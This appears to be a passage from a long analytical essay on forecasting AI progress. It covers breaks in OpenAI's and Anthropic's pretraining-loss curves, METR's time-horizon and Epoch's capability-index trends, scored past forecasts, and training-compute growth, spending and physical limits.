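OpenAI's chart shows a break in the trend over time, but not whether the relation between compute and loss also changed. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of dates. If OpenAI began to increase compute faster in 2026, loss could start falling much faster over time while staying on the same curve against compute. With Kaplan's exponent of 0.05, a fall from 0.90 to 0.78 would take roughly 16 times as much compute. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the exponent comes from much older models and a different kind of text, and a loss floor like Chinchilla's 1.69 would raise the compute required.

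### Why the loss fell faster

One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, the user gw (2026) argued that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Then, around March 2026, it finished a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as the product of two years of research. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and used the computing capacity it had built up in the meantime. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, so OpenAI had time for another before GPT-6.2 that autumn. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat" and faults METR for leaving it out.

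The long stall before 2026 supports this account, and so does a rough calculation. From GPT-3.5 in 2022 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, OpenAI's lowest loss fell from 0.99 to 0.876, or by 0.04 to 0.05 a year. At that pace, loss would have reached 0.79 to 0.81 by November 2026. METR's steeper line reaches about 0.78. By this measure, OpenAI spent most of 2026 returning to its earlier pace. The calculation is weak evidence because it uses only two models, and one of them, GPT-4.5, was unusually large. Some signs also suggest that OpenAI has exceeded the old pace. The Rupture Brief reports that models began to solve open math problems at a loss of about 0.76, and Mowshowitz points to a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the unreleased model.

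A second possibility is that AI has sped up the research. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, where a METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes the findings. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before and was confident that faster growth in compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI, but thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025.

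The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check much of the reasoning. The estimates also concern benchmark scores at Anthropic, not pretraining loss at OpenAI. According to The Rupture Brief, Pachocki says OpenAI's models help researchers turn ideas into results but do not yet drive a research program, and he expects that AI could bring major advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. AI assistance may well have contributed to the fall in 2026, but a doubling of research speed would not by itself produce a sevenfold change in slope.

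Better training data could also lower loss. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every kind of pairing of public datasets and model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 12, and better model design reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, they would raise efficiency 44-fold in six years, or a little less than double it each year. With Kaplan's exponent, that would lower a loss of 0.90 by about 0.03 a year, which is close to OpenAI's old slope and far below the new one. Data would have had to improve much faster in 2026 to account for the bend. Patel and Han's largest models used only about one sixty-thousandth of Chinchilla's compute, so the proportions may differ at OpenAI's scale.

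Patel and Han chose not to compare their models by loss on a fixed text, because that comparison is not valid for models trained on different data. OpenAI's chart uses that comparison. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the chart's shape may be an artifact of measurement. Developers now train models on more code, so loss on code could fall faster than loss on text in general. Ivanov tested this by measuring loss on code, web pages and a miscellaneous collection. The three measures were strongly correlated across the 19 open models, and his main result barely changed. This makes Ord's explanation less likely but does not rule it out, since nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the test on its models. Mowshowitz also doubts the explanation but notes that OpenAI says its set of held-out code is small.

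Mowshowitz raises another measurement problem, which concerns the earlier years. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, and its chart may not correct for this. If the new method produced 5 percent fewer tokens for the same code, a model that predicted the code equally well would have about 5 percent more loss per token. At a loss of 0.90, that is about 0.045, or two years of progress at the old slope. The change could therefore account for some of the apparent stall, but a single change in 2024 would not explain why loss fell so quickly two years later.

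### Anthropic's loss curve

Data from a second company can help separate these explanations, since a backlog of research at OpenAI should not affect its rivals. On December 4, Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to Pachocki by publishing the loss of Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The curve runs from Claude 1 to the company's latest internal models, Faisal reports, and its lowest point is a model that Anthropic has not released. Anthropic measures loss on its own data, so only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable.

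Anthropic's loss also appears to have fallen faster in 2026, but METR considers the change less clear than OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR thinks the contrast may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling, which fits the catch-up explanation. Anthropic's smaller acceleration suggests that another factor also contributed, such as AI-assisted research or better data at both companies. Delayed research and unused compute therefore seem to be the best explanation for the size of OpenAI's break, but probably not a complete one.

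The explanations imply different forecasts for 2027. If OpenAI was mainly catching up, its loss should soon return to a slower decline, perhaps the earlier 0.04 to 0.05 a year. If AI is now doing much of the work, the decline could stay near 0.156 a year or steepen. After one year the two forecasts would differ by about 0.11, more than the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, so a few new models should be enough to tell them apart.

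Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break in early 2026 to match the one in loss. According to Techkoll, three METR researchers proposed a reason in a research note of December 5. Models also differ in how much they gain from using more output tokens before answering. Progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores while loss barely changes, as happened from GPT-4o to o3. If OpenAI's progress then shifted back toward pretraining, the two uneven sources of improvement could together produce a fairly steady rise in the index.

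METR presents this as a hypothesis. Whatever the reason, extending the ECI trend through 2026 produced good forecasts and extending OpenAI's loss trend produced bad ones, although both sets of forecasts covered many of the same models.

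## Benchmark trends before and after reasoning models

The ECI trend that held through 2026 began with the first reasoning models in September 2024. The time horizon, METR's best-known measure of AI progress, departed from its earlier trend around the same time.

### Turning test results into one number

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR assembles self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score. It pays skilled professionals to attempt them, and the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the length of the task. The AI model attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve of the form

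log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(task length)

and finds the length at which the log-odds are zero, which means a 50 percent chance. Suppose a model has even odds on two-hour tasks, and its odds double whenever the task is half as long. On one-hour tasks its odds are 2 to 1, and on half-hour tasks they are 4 to 1, or 80 percent. Its 50 percent horizon is therefore two hours and its 80 percent horizon is 30 minutes.

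A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works, since AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The model's even chance of success applies to two-hour tasks overall, not to each one. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

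The ECI has no human time in it. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test takers and the difficulty of the questions together. Epoch AI gives the formula for a similar index of math ability:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

where a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The ECI treats whole benchmarks in much the same way. Suppose a is 1 and a model scores 50 percent on an easy benchmark and 12 percent on a hard one. The hard benchmark is then 2 units more difficult. A newer model that scores 50 percent on the hard benchmark is 2 units more capable, even though the easy one, where the formula gives it 88 percent, has little room left to show the improvement. Epoch can therefore keep extending the scale as models master old benchmarks.

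Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that hours are easier to interpret than ECI points, but the ECI can combine many benchmarks because it doesn't need human completion times. METR also had no valid human times for 29 percent of its 228 tasks and used expert estimates instead.

### From seven months to four

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025). They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon for leading models since 2019 and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months. It already seemed to be growing faster among models from 2024, but there were too few of them to be sure.

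In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days over the long run, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Most later estimates for models released since 2024 are between three and a half and four months.

Over 24 months, a horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 11-fold (2^(24/7)), while one that doubles every 3.5 months grows about 116-fold (2^(24/3.5)). Starting from one hour, the horizon would reach about 11 hours, a long working day, on the old trend and about 116 hours, almost three working weeks, on the new one.

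METR's published measurements show which line was closer.

| Model | METR published | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |
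| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a work week |

If a work week is 40 hours, the horizon grew about 26-fold in the 19 months from o3 to GPT-6 Astra, doubling every four months. The earlier trend, extended from o3, would have reached only 10 hours.

The later figures are much less precise than the earlier ones. METR can't locate a model's 50 percent point without tasks that the model usually fails, and it was running out of them. None of the roughly 230 tasks it had in March was longer than 30 hours (METR, 2026). The 95 percent interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to 66 hours. Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

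On November 20, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports results from a suite with longer and more open-ended tasks. The work-week estimate comes from that update, as does the doubling time of 3.6 months given in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). Part of the rise since May could be due to the change in tasks.

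### Eight curves and four measures

An apparent acceleration between two points on a chart can be noise, so Epoch compared eight curves on four measures of capability in an April 2026 study. The measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, the math index, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

The simplest curve was a single straight line. Another had two lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. A third allowed at most one bend, at whatever date fitted best. The other five accelerated, some gently. The most extreme was a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a finite date.

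Epoch scored the curves with a step-ahead test, measuring each curve's errors on models from the next six months. Because a busy month of releases can look like fast progress, Epoch prepared the data in four ways, and its main conclusions held in all of them. It also checked whether removing a single model or a short stretch of data would change which curve scored best.

The two separate lines, which give reasoning models a jump and a steeper slope, did best on the ECI, the time horizon and the math index. But several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine a growth rate. The choice matters a great deal for forecasting because two straight lines imply that progress will continue at its present pace, while an accelerating curve implies that it will keep getting faster.

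The two-line curve also benefits from hindsight. Epoch's test on the ECI starts in June 2024, three months before the first reasoning model, o1-preview. Nobody could have known then that the curve would need a second line, or where that line would start. Abramowitz's step-ahead test of his election equation had a similar weakness.

Whether reasoning caused the break is also uncertain. Within a few months, developers started training models more heavily with reinforcement learning, let them use more computation when answering, and had them write out their reasoning. Epoch's split captures all these changes together. When analysts estimate the date of the bend from the data instead of choosing it in advance, METR's series tends to bend in spring 2024, before o1-preview. That would fit an earlier increase in reinforcement learning better than the arrival of written reasoning, although a date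 estimated from so few models could easily be off by several months.

A single line fitted the WeirdML data best, showing no acceleration. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions in which developers have recently been training them. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break in the trend.

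### Beyond math and programming

Epoch warns that its three accelerating measures concentrate on math and programming. Both fields are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers, and AI companies have deliberately worked on them. A forecaster who applies the faster trend to other kinds of work is carrying it into a new regime, even if the year is the same.

Results on other work are weaker. METR's November suite included tasks that need judgment, such as designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them,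 including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

These results show weaker performance outside math and programming, but performance there can improve just as fast. In earlier work, METR found exponential growth in several other fields, from very different starting points. METR (2026) reports that time horizons for math were similar to those for software, while those for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter.

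Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the slope is lower too. He compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about work inside the companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If the real horizons were growing at the benchmark pace, a 33-fold gap would amount to a delay of about 18 months, since 33 is about five doublings of 3.6 months each. But Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October, so the gap was widening. Although this evidence covers only four months at one company, it is the kind needed to decide whether the benchmark slope carries over to ordinary work, and so far it suggests that it does not fully do so.

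### The forecast of a plateau

Many technologies improve slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach a limit. The resulting S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, looks exponential in its early part. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models up to November 2025. Their sigmoid's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was June 6, 2025. The mean squared error was 27 for the sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential.

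That comparison depends heavily on the scale. Ge and colleagues fitted the sigmoid to the horizons themselves, while METR fits their logarithms. If a model has a horizon of two seconds, a forecast of two minutes is a tiny error on the raw scale but an enormous one on the logarithmic scale. The sigmoid's good score therefore came mostly from fitting the last few models.

The simple sigmoid had already failed before the paper appeared in February. A sigmoid reaches half its final height at its inflection point. METR's measurements on either side of June 2025 were 1 hour 32 minutes and 1 hour 50 minutes, so a curve passing near them would level off between three and four hours. The 15 models did not include Claude Opus 4.5, which METR had measured at about five hours in December. Later in February, METR published its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, with a very wide interval whose lower end was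 still above five hours.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a more interesting model, in which the base model and its reasoning ability multiply each other:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The model multiplies two sigmoids, one for base models and one for reasoning. When one levels off, the other can keep the product growing, so a series of separate advances can look like a single exponential. In the fit, base models passed their inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning would pass its own on June 6, 2026. The forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 3, 2026, and then began to level off.

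By then each part would have covered more than half its range, so each could less than double and the horizon could grow less than fourfold. METR's trend of doubling every seven months, extended from GPT-5, reaches about 7 hours in July 2026. Four times that is under 30 hours, and GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a work week is already longer. The comparison is rough because the task suite is new, but a doubling time of 3.6 months is hard to reconcile with a plateau that should have started in the summer.

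The general argument could still be right even though the forecast failed. Ge and colleagues presented their model as a plausible alternative rather than a rigorous forecast, and said that progress would plateau unless there was another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning. A defender could say that one has since occurred. The idea is therefore hard to refute, because any continued growth can count as the start of another sigmoid. It also doesn't help much in predicting when progress will plateau. METR had declined to fit this kind of curve because, until growth has visibly slowed, small changes in the data can drastically change the estimated ceiling.

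### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

On METR's chart, the distance from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is the same as the distance from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether these steps are also equal increases in difficulty for AI models. They reanalyzed the results of 26 models, using a flexible curve instead of a straight line to relate a task's difficulty to the time it takes humans.

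Difficulty rose steadily with task length, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it barely rose. A model that could do 3-minute tasks was therefore already close to doing 30-minute ones. The curve predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than the straight line did on all 12 scores. Most of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes and GPT-5's was over two hours, so the models between them crossed the flat stretch. Part of that rise is therefore weak evidence of greater capability. But the recent doublings took place far above 30 minutes, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted each model's estimated ability on a suitable scale, instead of converting it into human time, the result was almost identical to METR's chart. They mainly warn that difficulty could have another flat or steep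 stretch for tasks longer than those METR has measured. METR (2026) adds that its tasks are self-contained, while most human projects that last months require collaboration, so a horizon of months would be hard to interpret.

Errors in the human times have little effect on the growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for people who failed a task and for tasks that few people tried, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But counting failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28 to 47 percent, and the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 if METR's testers were consistently faster or slower than typical professionals. In the terms of an election equation, the slope is more reliable than the level. The slope could still be biased if METR hired stronger people for harder tasks, because the long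 tasks would then look shorter than they are.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to comparing benchmark trends at all, because no measure of AI capability has units like degrees Celsius, where one more degree is the same amount of extra heat anywhere on the scale. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much. For example, horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours rise by equal steps on a logarithmic scale and by growing steps in hours, and the results alone don't show which scale is closer to capability.

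This is a serious problem for claims that AI is accelerating gradually, because a change of scale can turn an accelerating curve into a straight line. It is less of a problem for claims of a sudden break, because a smooth change of scale stretches the chart by nearly the same factor just before and just after a bend, so the bend remains. Epoch found a break on three measures with different units, which is some reassurance, though with so few models a sharp bend can be hard to tell from a gentle curve. Forecasters can also still predict the measure itself, since a prediction of 24 hours on METR's tasks can be checked without settling what an hour means.

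### Separate breaks at OpenAI and Anthropic

Epoch's trend lines follow the best model from any company. The blogger nostalgebraist has argued that this hides the real pattern, which is that OpenAI and Anthropic each had one break in trend, at different dates.

In an invented example, two companies each improve by 6 points a year, apart from one jump each. The first starts at 100 and jumps by an extra 8 points after one year. The second starts at 99 and jumps by an extra 16 points after two years. The best score is 100 at the start, 114 after the first jump and 127 after the second. A line fitted to those three scores rises by 13.5 points a year and predicts about 141 for the third year. The actual best score is 133, because neither company jumps again and the leader gains only its usual 6 points.

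If the recent ECI trend arose this way, its steady slope would be partly a coincidence of timing. The two companies do have different strengths. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scores a record 170 on a math-only version of the index, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 leads on software engineering by 167 to 164. A single index of the best model can switch from tracking one company's progress to tracking the other's without showing the switch.

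A jump alone does not seem enough to explain Anthropic's trend. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's models, some of them unreleased, on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. He thinks METR's assessment rules out a jump with no change in slope. A jump at Claude Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fits well. The fit is only suggestive, because he expected this pattern before he looked and had to guess which unnamed internal models belonged to the Mythos family. Still, it favors a mixed account, in which one company had a late jump and also began to improve faster. If so, a forecaster who extends the pooled line would overestimate future progress, but by less than in the invented example.

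Fitting each company's results separately would be the natural test, but it leaves even fewer models on each side of a break. Forecasters would also still have to predict which company will lead next year.

### Scoring the forecasts

Benchmark forecasts made before reasoning models were often too cautious. In August 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt had professional forecasters predict the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems on which AI then scored about 7 percent. They expected 13 percent by June 2022, but the result was 50 percent. In 2022, participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament predicted when an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median answer was 2035 among people with outstanding forecasting records and 2030 among subject experts, but AI reached that standard in July 2025.

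The MATH forecast failed two years before o1-preview, so reasoning models cannot explain that error. The Olympiad forecast did run across the break.

In February 2025 Govind Pimpale and colleagues predicted that by the start of 2026 the best AI agents would score 87 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and that agents with only simple tools would score 54 percent. The best score was about 81 percent, slightly below the forecast, but a simple agent had reached about 74 percent, far above it. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress from April 2025, projected a best score of 85 percent by the end of August 2025. A comment by Aaron Staley in tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025) put the actual figure at 75 percent. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for an eight-hour time horizon by that August, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning,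 but GPT-5 reached little more than two hours.

Forecasts made after the break could still rely too heavily on the old trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reviews Cotra's January 2026 prediction, made when the longest horizon was about five hours. Horizons had been doubling slightly less than twice a year since 2019, which implied just under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised her median to 24 hours in case the faster recent pace was real, and put a 20 percent chance on more than about 40 hours. By early March, after the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, she considered her forecast much too conservative. Doubling every 3.6 months would have given about 50 hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a work week is close to the top of her range, so her median was too low but her range was not unreasonable.

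Another forecast from a long trend did worse. It used data on models from 2019 to April 2026 to predict how long a task models could do without writing out any reasoning. The median forecast was that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by 2030. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes already. The model could do nearly all the tasks, so the plausible range is wide, from 8 minutes to an hour, but even 8 minutes is above the forecast for 2028.

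| What was forecast | Made | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best MATH score, June 2022 | 2021 | 13% | 50% | too low |
| Olympiad gold standard | 2022 | 2030 or 2035 | 2025 | too slow |
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, start of 2026 | February 2025 | 87% | about 81% | too high |
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, August 2025 | April 2025 | 85% | 75% | too high |
| Time horizon, end of 2026 | January 2026 | 24 hours | about 40 hours by November | too low |
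| Horizon without written reasoning, 2028 | 2026 | 7 minutes | 15 to 40 minutes in 2026 | too low |

These few well-known forecasts are not a random sample. Among them, most that relied on a long past trend or on cautious judgment were too low, and the scenario that assumed further acceleration was too high.

A forecast that used only data from the new regime did better. In *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, Donahue (2026) related general capability scores to METR's time horizons for the 14 models from the reasoning era. In April, before METR had measured Claude Mythos, he predicted a horizon of 16 hours. METR later measured at least 16 hours, which is consistent with the forecast but also with a much longer horizon.

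## Training-compute trends when investment changes

Benchmark scores rose while AI companies spent more and more on training compute, so a forecaster who extends a trend in scores also assumes spending will keep growing. Forecasts of compute itself go back to 2018, and the first well-known trend broke around the time OpenAI published it.

### The trend of 2018

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Before 2012, it had doubled about every two years. Six more years on the faster trend would have meant about 21 doublings (72 / 3.4), or a 2.4-million-fold increase. This result is very sensitive to the doubling time. OpenAI first published a figure of 3.5 months, as quoted by AI Impacts, which would give a 1.6-million-fold increase.

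Training compute has grown far more slowly. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated growth at four to five times a year, and 4.5 times a year for six years is an 8,300-fold increase. The November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives five times a year for leading language models since 2020, or 15,600-fold over six years. Even six times a year, the top of the 90 percent interval, would be only 47,000-fold.

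OpenAI's series ended with AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind trained in 2017 with about 1.6 × 10^23 operations. Multiplying that figure by 2.4 million gives almost 4 × 10^29 operations for the end of 2023. The largest model at that time, Google's Gemini Ultra, was trained with about 5 × 10^25, so the forecast would have been too high by a factor of nearly 8,000.

Part of that error comes from the starting point. AlphaGo Zero used far more compute than other models of its day, mostly to simulate the games that generated its training data. Epoch estimates that compute at the frontier has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. Even at that rate, a forecast that starts from AlphaGo Zero is 18 times too high. Epoch leaves the program out of its trend for this reason.

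### Growth from a low base

OpenAI attributed the trend partly to better chips, but mainly to researchers' success in using more chips at once and their willingness to pay for them. The largest runs in 2018 used hardware that cost only a few million dollars, so spending could grow much faster than the economy for a while. OpenAI acknowledged that cost would eventually limit the trend, but thought it a mistake to be confident that this would happen soon. A month later, Greg Brockman told Congress, "We expect this trend to continue" (*Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*). He also made a safer prediction, which proved correct, of substantial increases every year for at least five years.

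*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) estimated how long spending could sustain the growth in training compute. Training compute was growing about tenfold a year, while the price of compute fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Starting from $10 million, that cost would reach $20 billion, roughly the annual research budget of Amazon or Google, in about four years, and $200 billion, or 1 percent of American GDP, in five or six. Even hardware a thousand times cheaper would have extended the trend to only about ten years.

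OpenAI's budget shows how unusual the early growth was. Quartz (2026) reports that the company spent about $30 million on computing in 2017 and projected $50 billion for 2026, which means spending multiplied by an average of only 2.3 each year. At the slower of Carey's two rates, the 2026 budget would have been about $80 trillion, most of the world's economic output.

Carey calculated an upper limit, and growth slowed well before reaching it. Epoch dates the slowdown to around 2018, with an interval from October 2016 to August 2019, so the trend may have ended before OpenAI described it. Epoch suggests, though not confidently, that developers could scale up quickly at first because early experiments were small compared with the computing power already available, and that growth slowed once they needed large dedicated clusters. But language models followed a similar pattern. Their training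 compute grew very fast until they caught up with the largest AI systems in about 2020, and then grew about fivefold a year.

The slower trend has a better record. Starting from GPT-3 in May 2020, growth of four to five times a year gives 4 to 8 × 10^25 operations for December 2023, close to Gemini Ultra's 5 × 10^25. But this test relies on hindsight, because Epoch estimated the growth rate partly from the models being predicted. Using only data up to June 2020, Epoch found growth of 3.2 times a year among notable models and 6.9 among the largest. Extended from GPT-3 to December 2023, those rates give 2 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26 operations. Gemini Ultra's figure falls between these estimates, but the higher one is fifteen times the lower.

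Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, which also fits growth of four to five times a year. It remains the largest training run Epoch knows of. At five times a year, a record run in December 2026 should be about ten times as large. Outsiders cannot check whether such a run exists, because companies have disclosed little about the compute behind their leading models since early 2025.

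### Chips, time and money

Compute grows when developers use more chips, run them for longer or buy faster ones. Epoch AI estimated how much each of these contributed to the growth for leading models since 2018.

| Source of growth | Increase per year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69 times | 40% |
| Longer training | 1.53 times | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41 times | 27% |

The three factors multiply, so Epoch calculated the shares from their logarithms. The product of the factors is 3.6, somewhat below the 4.2 that Epoch measured directly, because Epoch lacks some of the data for many models.

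The number of chips is only a rough guide to spending, since newer chips cost more and longer runs also cost money. Training costs themselves have grown 3.5-fold a year, while compute has grown fivefold. The remaining factor of about 1.4 comes from getting more compute for each dollar. Most of the trend therefore depends on companies being willing and able to keep spending more.

Longer training runs should soon stop adding to the growth in training compute. According to Epoch AI, runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense because developers miss out on better methods and chips released in the meantime, and leading models should reach that length around 2027, give or take two years. Training time has recently grown 1.4 times a year. If it stopped growing, compute growth of five times a year would fall to 3.6 times, and the increase over three years would be 46-fold instead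 of 125-fold. Developers could make up the difference by buying more chips. Forecasters can see the cause of this break in advance, unlike the causes of most breaks in election models.

### Physical limits and forecasts of them

In August 2024 Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of several constraints would allow by 2030.

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030 (operations) |
|---|---|
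| Power at a single site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip manufacturing | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays within the computation | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations was probably feasible, which would be enough for compute to keep growing about fourfold a year. It also concluded that power would be the first limit. Such a run would use 5,000 times as much compute as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which needed 27 megawatts. But Epoch expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, simpler arithmetic to halve the energy needed, and training to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so it would rise about 200-fold, to nearly 6 gigawatts.

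These forecasts have held up fairly well so far. Epoch expected chip packaging and the supply of fast memory to limit production, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that they did in 2025. The largest data centers now approach a gigawatt, so the forecast of 1-to-5-gigawatt sites by 2030 looks achievable. However, the estimates concern what is physically possible and show little about whether companies will pay for it.

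Epoch AI's September 2025 forecast of a slowdown has done less well. Epoch argued that larger projects take longer to build. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost at once, but a large data center takes one to three years and a new chip factory four or five. Investors also want returns before they commit to the next expansion. Epoch's best guess was that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of delay. With those delays, OpenAI's stock of computing equipment, then worth over $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year, would reach a trillion dollars around 2035 instead of 2030.

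OpenAI's spending then sped up, with $50 billion projected for 2026, about three times what it spent in 2025. Part of that increase reflects higher prices, since the cost of renting AI chips rose about 30 percent in early 2026. Construction times have not clearly lengthened. In 2025 Epoch expected Meta's Hyperion data center in late 2029 or 2030, but it now expects Hyperion to have more than twice the capacity of today's largest site by January 2028. The slowdown has not started when forecast, though one year is too short to refute a forecast about the 2030s.

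### Investment in 2026

Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies would spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure that year and still not meet demand. Short-range forecasts of such spending can be very accurate. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a February projection of $155.1 billion for the first quarter and an actual figure of $156.1 billion. Companies announce plans and sign contracts months ahead, so forecasting the next quarter is mostly a matter of adding up decisions they have already made, which isn't possible for 2030.

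Revenue has helped pay for the growth in compute. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of the year to $105 billion in August, according to Epoch AI (2026). Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023 (Epoch AI's *Our latest work*). Epoch AI also identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's data centers, much of it arranged before the company's revenue surged, so lenders were relying on what they expected Anthropic to earn. As with the firms in Lucas's investment tax credit example, a change in expectations could alter the trend before anything else does.

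Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes another limit, the world's total stock of AI compute. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025. OpenAI's share of the total therefore grew, and Anthropic's probably did too. If the two companies together have 20 percent of the world's AI compute, and their compute keeps growing fourfold a year while the total grows threefold, their share would double in two and a half years and pass 80 percent within five. They would use all of it after about five and a half years, or three and a half if the total grows 2.5-fold a year.

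After that, their compute can grow no faster than the world's supply. To keep up fourfold growth, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from about $1 trillion. Epoch thinks this is possible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth, and it expects a "new regime" within a few years. Progress could still continue, because companies would add chips every year and could find better ways to use them.

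### What slower compute would do to the time horizon

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model to estimate how a slowdown in compute growth would affect METR's time horizon. In the model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which measures how much an AI system gets out of each operation. Algorithmic efficiency improves through researchers' experiments, which also use compute. For this improvement, the paper uses a standard economic model in which new ideas may become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

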